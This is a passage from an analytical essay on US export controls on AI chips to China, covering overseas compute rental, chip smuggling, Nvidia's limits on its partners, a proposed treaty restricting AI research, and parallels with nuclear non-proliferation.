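Other developers followed Alibaba and ByteDance. The White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, at a site in Thailand. MiniMax rented at home and abroad, and Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 chips in South-East Asia from Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million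 H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk partly inferred who the tenants are. If its inference is right, a government could cut off most of this capacity by dealing with a few operators.

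### How much compute rental added

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from rentals reported by journalists. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, excluding what the leading American laboratories use left 11 million, and a closer look at the less well-known buyers left 9 million. The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rent all of these remaining chips, so it mainly shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows about the rentals. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

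The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that King's lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, modeled China's whole supply as the sum of Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the institute estimated in October 2026 that rental provided 1 million of that year's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. It expected rental to provide 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

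| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Importance of rental |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, from King's lower bound | 670,000 | adds about 60% to other compute |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 22% of the total |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% of the total |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | a third of the compute suitable for frontier training |

The two institutes disagree more about the rest of China's compute than about rental. An increase of 60% implies that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources, close to what Epoch AI's figures imply it had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress's estimate is higher, at 3.6 million, probably because it includes smuggled chips and most of another year's supply. Totals are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total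 of about 2.8 million by working backwards from what Chinese companies appeared to need, though its author says this involved a lot of guesswork.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's total compute but a third of the compute developers could use to train the most advanced models. Their share is higher for training because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

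At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 670,000 H100s could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about three weeks. No Chinese developer could have trained that fast, because several companies shared the chips and used many of them to serve customers. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But a developer with 67,000 of these chips in one cluster could have finished such a run in about seven months.

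### Smuggled chips and DeepSeek's stockpile

By the end of 2025, smuggling may have brought China as much compute as King's lower bound for rental. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, based on averaging simulated results from two methods. For the first, Epoch's researchers added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000. They then allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived, assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the traffic, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, they estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and how much each sells, and got 700,000.

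Two of the alleged cases account for about 90% of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The true total could be near the low end of Epoch's range if investigators have found most of the large schemes, or far above the median if they have missed several of that size.

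Chinese companies have built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but industry insiders say these fall far short of what training needs, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 B300s, which is useful for experiments but small for a flagship model.

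Black-market prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. Tom's Hardware reported that a B300 rack, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million in China in autumn 2026. At that price, a developer that can't raise more money gets about a fifth as much hardware, so export controls limit its compute even when smugglers evade them.

DeepSeek needed less help from abroad. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trained in China, on a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips bought before the export bans took effect. The H800s it used for V3 were legal exports until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. But each year that stockpile falls further behind the chips American developers have. The Irish Times reports that Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to work on the next generation of Chinese chips.

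### Nvidia's limits on its partners

Before the November rule, Nvidia had already told the cloud companies around the world that buy its chips that at least 51% of their services had to go to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Nvidia's sales teams gave the instruction verbally, and the company had neither confirmed nor denied it when the report appeared. Existing leases could continue, so the limit affected only new ones.

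A data centre that followed this instruction could not have a Chinese company as its majority user. BIS now says that such an arrangement has needed a licence since 2023, and Nvidia may have chosen the figure with a majority-user test in mind. One operator in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and a data centre that can't find them may have to cut back.

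Nvidia also more than halved the number of authorised buyers in Asia, and required South-East Asian companies that want to become official partners to install software that tracks the chips. The shorter list of buyers made smuggling harder and pushed more Chinese companies towards leasing. These measures show that a supplier of a dominant chip can control its customers' customers without any new law. But Nvidia can easily withdraw a verbal instruction, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for selling more to China.

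### Events since the November rule

By early December 2026, the evidence about the rule's effects on training consisted mostly of expectations.

| Company | Reported effect or plan | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release and could slip to early 2027 or later | two unnamed people for the missed date, one for the forecast |
| Moonshot | its interval between major releases could grow from 6 months to 12 or more without overseas compute | one unnamed person |
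| Tencent | the rule will probably affect training timelines | its president, on an earnings call |
| DeepSeek | it is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips | unnamed people |
| Alibaba | it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips | its chief executive |

Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot responded to Reuters before it published its report, which The Business Times carries. The source on Moonshot expects the company's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 if the company kept to its six-month schedule. The same source said that computing capacity inside China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad.

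Moonshot has since abandoned a $150 million deal for B300s in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites an article in The Information based on two people with direct knowledge. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with a typical 15%. The Jakarta Post takes this as a sign of how badly Moonshot needed chips, while Tom's Hardware suggests that cloud companies and their lenders were charging Chinese customers for the risk of a ban. Both explanations are plausible, and charging for that risk turned out to be sensible.

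On 6 November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for computing capacity in Europe. One source said the talks covered clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, which Moonshot wanted for serving users. In late November, one unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot had stepped up its efforts to rent there. But the limit on how many chips a data centre may offer Chinese customers without a licence also applies in Europe, and 8,000 B200s are about 24 times that limit.

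Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News, but he did not say by how many months. His statement is better evidence of a setback than the anonymous ones, because he made it publicly and had no obvious reason to make the company's prospects sound worse. Alibaba told investors that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

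Suppliers and lenders have also become more cautious. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Bankers are reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use, according to the Wall Street Journal. The rule can therefore slow new capacity even before BIS refuses any licences.

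The reports about Chinese chips are inconclusive. DeepSeek has apparently not confirmed that it is training V5 on Huawei's Ascends, and a finished model would show only that the chips were good enough for a model of that size and quality. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen models on in-house chips, but "training" could mean anything from the whole run to the less demanding later stages. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Feng, still counts Alibaba among the developers that depend most on overseas Nvidia chips. Alibaba's chips may also come from a foreign factory, and the November rule makes such orders harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies expect to get up to 3.5 million chips from domestic designers in 2026, about 1 million of them made outside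 China.

### Do the delays support the compute claim?

The missed date for GLM-5.5 is weak evidence that these developers lack compute, though that would be the simplest explanation if they slow down despite having the recipe. The rule took effect on 19 November, and a model due that month must already have been nearly finished or late. One of Reuters' sources attributes part of the delay to American developers' success in blocking distillation. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model GLM-5.4 builds on, with roughly 3 trillion parameters compared with 750 billion, and such an increase can itself cause problems.

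Moonshot's case bears more directly on compute, because it rents chips for training and prefers overseas providers. But it has probably lost little of its existing capacity. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the cancelled Indonesian cluster was not due to start operating until 2027 at the earliest. The twelve-month interval is a forecast that assumes Moonshot loses all overseas access, but BIS may grant some licences. Blocked distillation is also slowing Moonshot down, so even a late K4 would not show how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

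Enforcement is uncertain too. ChinaTalk questions whether the Commerce Department will apply a rule that other parts of the government wrote. It also notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exception for recommendation systems broadly, much of the capacity at those sites could remain available. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Chinese companies are also exploring rentals in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China.

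Better evidence of a compute shortage comes from before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026, soon after releasing Kimi K3, because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use it (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free chips for training. This suggests that a developer short of compute can protect its most important training run for a while by giving its users worse service.

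ChinaTalk estimated how long the rule might set China back, using a model that counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title implies that the rule stops about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the delay in models' capabilities to be smaller than the delay in compute.

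### Do strong Chinese models support the know-how claim?

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones through four years of controls. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) treated Kimi K3 as proof that China can close the gap quickly.

The gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. If a leader gains the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year, as in the earlier example of the performance effect, a follower that uses the same methods with a sixteenth of the compute has a lag of

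log(16) ÷ log(15) ≈ 1.02 years.

According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, the Institute for Progress reached a similar figure, estimating that the gap would be about 13 months without distillation. It put the actual gap at about 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation. My calculation can't identify the cause, because it compares national totals and assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best models. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up about half a year with something other than their own chips.

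This supports the know-how claim only in part, because most of these developers were still using the restricted chips. Moonshot rented chips overseas and, according to the White House, used Blackwells. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Blackwells. If so, Kimi K3's success is evidence that an export ban fails when rental remains legal, and we can infer little from it about what Moonshot could build without American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes the same argument about Chinese AI as a whole.

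DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger example for the know-how claim, because a developer could repeat its training run even within the November rule's limit. But V3 is a 2024 model, and DeepSeek's ability to build it with few chips doesn't show that a developer could do the same with a frontier model in 2027.

A fairer test will be possible after February. Blocked distillation affects both Z.ai and Moonshot, but overseas rental matters more to Moonshot. Z.ai has worked with Huawei to adapt its training to Ascend chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind its schedule than Z.ai does, the loss of compute is more likely to be the cause than blocked distillation. If DeepSeek's V5 is close to the American frontier and was trained mainly on Huawei's chips, that would be the best evidence yet that developers can get around both the export ban and the rental rule. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning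 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Huang and others argue that cutting China off from American chips encourages it to build a chip industry that American rules cannot control. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because so much of their software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. As long as they can rent Nvidia chips, they have little reason to make the difficult move to Huawei's system, but once they have moved, they may not come back. Tencent's Lau told investors that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicts that the shift will become irreversible when Chinese hardware and software work well together.

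Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links American controls to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity probably led to many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have published. If so, the controls have also improved the public recipe, which benefits every other follower. The timing fits, but China was already trying to build up its chip industry before 2022, so timing alone can't show how much of the progress came from the controls.

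Supporters of controls reply that Beijing has already decided to become self-sufficient. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders believe they cannot depend on other countries' technology. China's treatment of the H200 chip supports his view. The United States has allowed some sales since January 2026, but about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong in autumn because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. By turning away chips it could buy, Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers whatever Washington does.

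More demand also can't help Huawei much while it can't make enough chips for its existing customers. Tom's Hardware puts 2026 demand for Chinese AI chips at far more than 5 million and supply at 3.5 million at most. The shortages are in memory and advanced manufacturing, where American controls on equipment also apply. Blablová and Rahman (2025) replied similarly in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* when Huang claimed that China was "right behind us". They agreed that Chinese hardware was catching up on many measures, but thought major bottlenecks remained.

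The argument that controls backfire is therefore stronger for software than for production. Alibaba or Moonshot can rewrite its training code for Huawei's Ascend chips within a year or two if it has to, but a ban on Nvidia rentals won't help Huawei get lithography machines. Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, accepts that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts but expects the results to "take a while".

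*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms over the rest of the decade under two policies. One would channel Chinese rental through American cloud companies, and the other would be strict enforcement on rental, smuggling and H200 sales.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
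|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right that Chinese production would grow quickly under strict enforcement but slowly if rental continues, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would give it a larger lead in 2027. If controls make no difference to Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both years. On Rhodium's numbers, then, the backfire argument gives no reason to keep rental open before 2030. The argument depends on what happens afterwards, when a Chinese industry that had grown quickly could keep expanding and the United States could no longer cut off the supply.

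## Could the know-how be restricted as well?

A limit on chips stays effective for longer if developers trying to catch up don't learn the methods that would let them use fewer chips. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. If a developer keeps its new methods secret for six months, everyone else will need about three times as many chips to match it, unless they find equivalent methods themselves. If the yearly reduction is only threefold, they will need about 1.7 times as many.

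### Secrecy at the leading companies

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the data sources. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, but Google now discloses about as little as OpenAI does.

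Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that these unpublished methods are among the most valuable things American laboratories own. He expected the public recipe to become less useful because developers were running out of ordinary text to train on and would need new techniques, which the leading laboratories were inventing but no longer publishing. He thought that keeping these techniques secret would give the laboratories as much of an advantage as a far larger cluster, and that a rival could gain the same advantage for almost nothing by stealing them. He expected such theft because he considered the laboratories' security very poor.

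Later evidence supports Aschenbrenner more on how valuable the secrets are than on whether they can be kept. GPT-5 used less training compute than Grok 4, which suggests that OpenAI knew something xAI didn't. But OpenAI's method for training reasoning models, probably its most important secret of 2024, gave it only a four-month lead over DeepSeek's published version.

Methods spread partly because people change jobs. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take documents to a new employer, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-2025 and nearly caught up with the leaders in April 2026. But Meta also had plenty of chips, so it's unclear how much the new staff contributed to its recovery.

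Outsiders can learn from the products too. A model's speed and price give clues to its size, and its answers can serve as training data. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI also keep adding to the public recipe, even when American companies don't publish their methods. Secrecy can therefore delay the spread of a leading company's newest methods by some months, but it can't remove what is already public.

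### The export control on model weights

The US government tried to protect the trained models themselves. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule placed an export control on the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted open-weight models. BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, as Morrison Foerster reports. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed a companion provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

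Protecting weights makes sense alongside a limit on training, because someone who steals the weights doesn't need a training run. But weights are the result of following the recipe and don't contain it, so the thief still wouldn't know how to train a better successor.

A control on weights also doesn't apply when an engineer explains the recipe to a new employer. Other export rules can cover unpublished technical information, but they generally exempt anything already published. The United States therefore had no way to recall DeepSeek's reports or the Olmo code.

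### A treaty that limits compute and research together

The most detailed proposal for restricting both compute and know-how comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop such development, possibly for decades. A technical body would run inspections, and either country could veto its decisions.

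The draft sets low limits. The costs and times below assume $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100.

| Training compute | Treatment under the draft | Rental cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed | up to $14,000 | up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million | 18 days to 5 years |
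| above 10^24 FLOP | banned | over $1.4 million | over 5 years |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the amount of compute the treaty would ban. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it would ban further training at or above 10^23 FLOP. Developers seeking approval would have to hand over their code and give supervised access to their data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

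Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Member countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because individuals rarely own that many and a smaller cluster would take years to complete a banned run.

They acknowledge that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit FLOP instead, and set the limits low to leave a margin for error.

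Scher and colleagues propose restricting research for the same reason. They use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which means the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls with it. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in about 14 months at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

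A steady decline in the compute needed for training would at least give governments some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about a sudden advance like the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A completely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips.

The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on decentralised training, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member countries would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

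### Could anyone enforce limits on research?

Inspectors can't observe what researchers are thinking about as they can count chips, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the researchers through interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. The technical body would also keep a list of approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized training run would be evidence of banned research.

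How practical this is depends on how many people inspectors would have to follow. GPT-5's announcement names 470 contributors, and DeepSeek-V3's report lists 199 authors. Scher and colleagues use such lists to estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. That is a manageable number, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions know the basics. The draft acknowledges that a few researchers using ordinary computers could escape notice.

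It would also be hard to define what the ban covers. A better way to train a model for drug discovery may work just as well for a general model, and officials would have to judge whether it would before anyone had tried it.

A ban on publishing and teaching would seriously restrict freedom of inquiry. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Their best opportunity came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb but later dropped the case.

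That attempt also backfired, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. It also turned the collection of such information into a civil-liberties cause, and a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. AI researchers would probably resist restrictions at least as strongly, because they have long published freely and most of their work has nothing to do with weapons.

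Critics might also fear that a government able to track researchers and centralise computing would use those powers to suppress opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence they could control might gain permanent power over everyone else. This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is possible and fairly near. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently worried enough to sign their draft agreement.

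Even a well-enforced research ban could only slow further improvement. Today's recipe would remain public, including the decentralised methods that could evade the 16-chip limit. In the earlier example, a limit of 10^25 FLOP keeps Grok 4's level of capability out of reach for 1.7 years if the compute needed falls tenfold a year. If a ban slowed the decline to twofold a year, the limit would work for 5.6 years. No one knows whether a ban would slow progress that much, and if the research continued in secret, regulators would have less warning of when to lower the limit.

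### Can AI systems rediscover what others keep secret?

Secrecy and research bans achieve less if others can easily rediscover the same methods, and AI systems now do some of this research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the models, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, according to Help Net Security.

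Independent testing has produced less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results.

Rediscovery may suit AI systems better than open-ended research does. A follower already knows that a result is possible, often knows roughly what kind of method produced it, and can test whether its own version works. This makes rediscovery closer to the well-defined tasks that OpenAI described. An outsider doesn't need to build such a system if a company sells access to one.

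Finding a training method still takes experiments, which require chips. An AI assistant can write the code for a thousand trials in an afternoon, but running the trials takes computing power, and so does running the assistant. AI assistants therefore help a developer with idle chips much more than one without. The leading developers have the same assistants and more chips, so they may find new methods faster than followers can rediscover the old ones.

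AI models that can do AI research would also weaken MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models couldn't speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run those models freely. The companies' 2026 reports cast doubt on that judgement. If running a model can produce better training methods, inspectors would also have to check what people use models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

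### Three physicists and a bomb design

Supporters of compute controls often compare chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, the fissile materials in nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison suggests that a government can let knowledge spread as long as it controls the scarce material. The American government once tested how far someone could get with public knowledge alone.

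In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The laboratory wanted to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one from unclassified sources, according to documents that Nautilus quotes. It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

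The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes the rules in an introduction to the declassified records. The physicists could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

They chose a plutonium bomb of the type used on Nagasaki, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium design used on Hiroshima. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The bomb would have fitted in a truck or an aeroplane, but not on a missile. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

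The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic bomb design from able people. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of new American doctorates. They also had an advantage over the wartime scientists because they knew a bomb was possible.

But Livermore never built the bomb. The project's report estimated that the country would need about $60 million, at the prices of the time, for a reactor and processing plants, and another $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

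### From a design to a working bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a bomb depends on skills that people learn only by practice, as well as on public knowledge. They thought that if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

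MacKenzie's book, which reprints the study, describes how countries struggled to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description and diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied at Los Alamos, but took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It first planned an atomic research centre of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master one part of it.

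This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out. Nearly all these countries also had to produce their own fissile material, so the dates don't show how long the bomb-building alone would have taken. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress practical experience. Machines that countries can buy have also replaced some of the old skills. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that people willing to take short cuts might still put together a crude device fairly quickly.

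Tacit knowledge probably protects AI methods less than it protected the atomic bomb, as the quick spread of OpenAI's reasoning method suggests. Soviet engineers had to build an industry to make plutonium and learn to cast explosives, whereas an AI developer can download another team's code, run it unchanged and test it cheaply on a small model. Practical experience may matter more on a cluster of 100,000 chips, because engineers can't use a small cluster to practise handling the failures that occur at that scale.

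### What control of fissile material achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, generally gets some of the credit, but countries also had reasons to hold back that were unrelated to control of material. Some could rely on an ally's weapons, and others decided a bomb would make them less safe.

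The controls did not stop every determined government. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed but later left. Iraq was a member, yet it bought equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and inspectors uncovered the details of its weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had not produced enough material for one bomb by then.

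Most nuclear powers got around the controls by making their own material. Because they couldn't buy it, they had to spend years building large plants that other countries might notice. Terrorist groups can't build such plants, so the controls work better against them than against states. Export controls on chips put China in a similar position. It can make its own chips through Huawei and SMIC, but slowly and in public view.

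### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips have far more ordinary uses than fissile material. Scher and colleagues count just over 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. Nvidia alone makes millions of AI chips a year. Their buyers include banks, hospitals and online shops, so restricting chips burdens more ordinary users.

Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. A country with uranium can make plutonium using 1940s technology, but nobody outside the Netherlands has yet matched ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind, while stored plutonium remains usable for decades.

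Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer that completes one training run can copy the model as often as it likes. Missing a single run may therefore mean that a government has failed completely, while missing a few kilograms of plutonium would leave it facing a few bombs.

The largest difference is that the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall 50-fold in one to four years, while a country still needs kilograms of plutonium for a first nuclear weapon. The IAEA has treated eight kilograms as enough for a bomb since the 1970s, although weapons designers have learned to get much more explosive power from the material. If plutonium requirements had fallen as fast as compute requirements may, eight kilograms would have become 160 grams before most countries had ratified the treaty.
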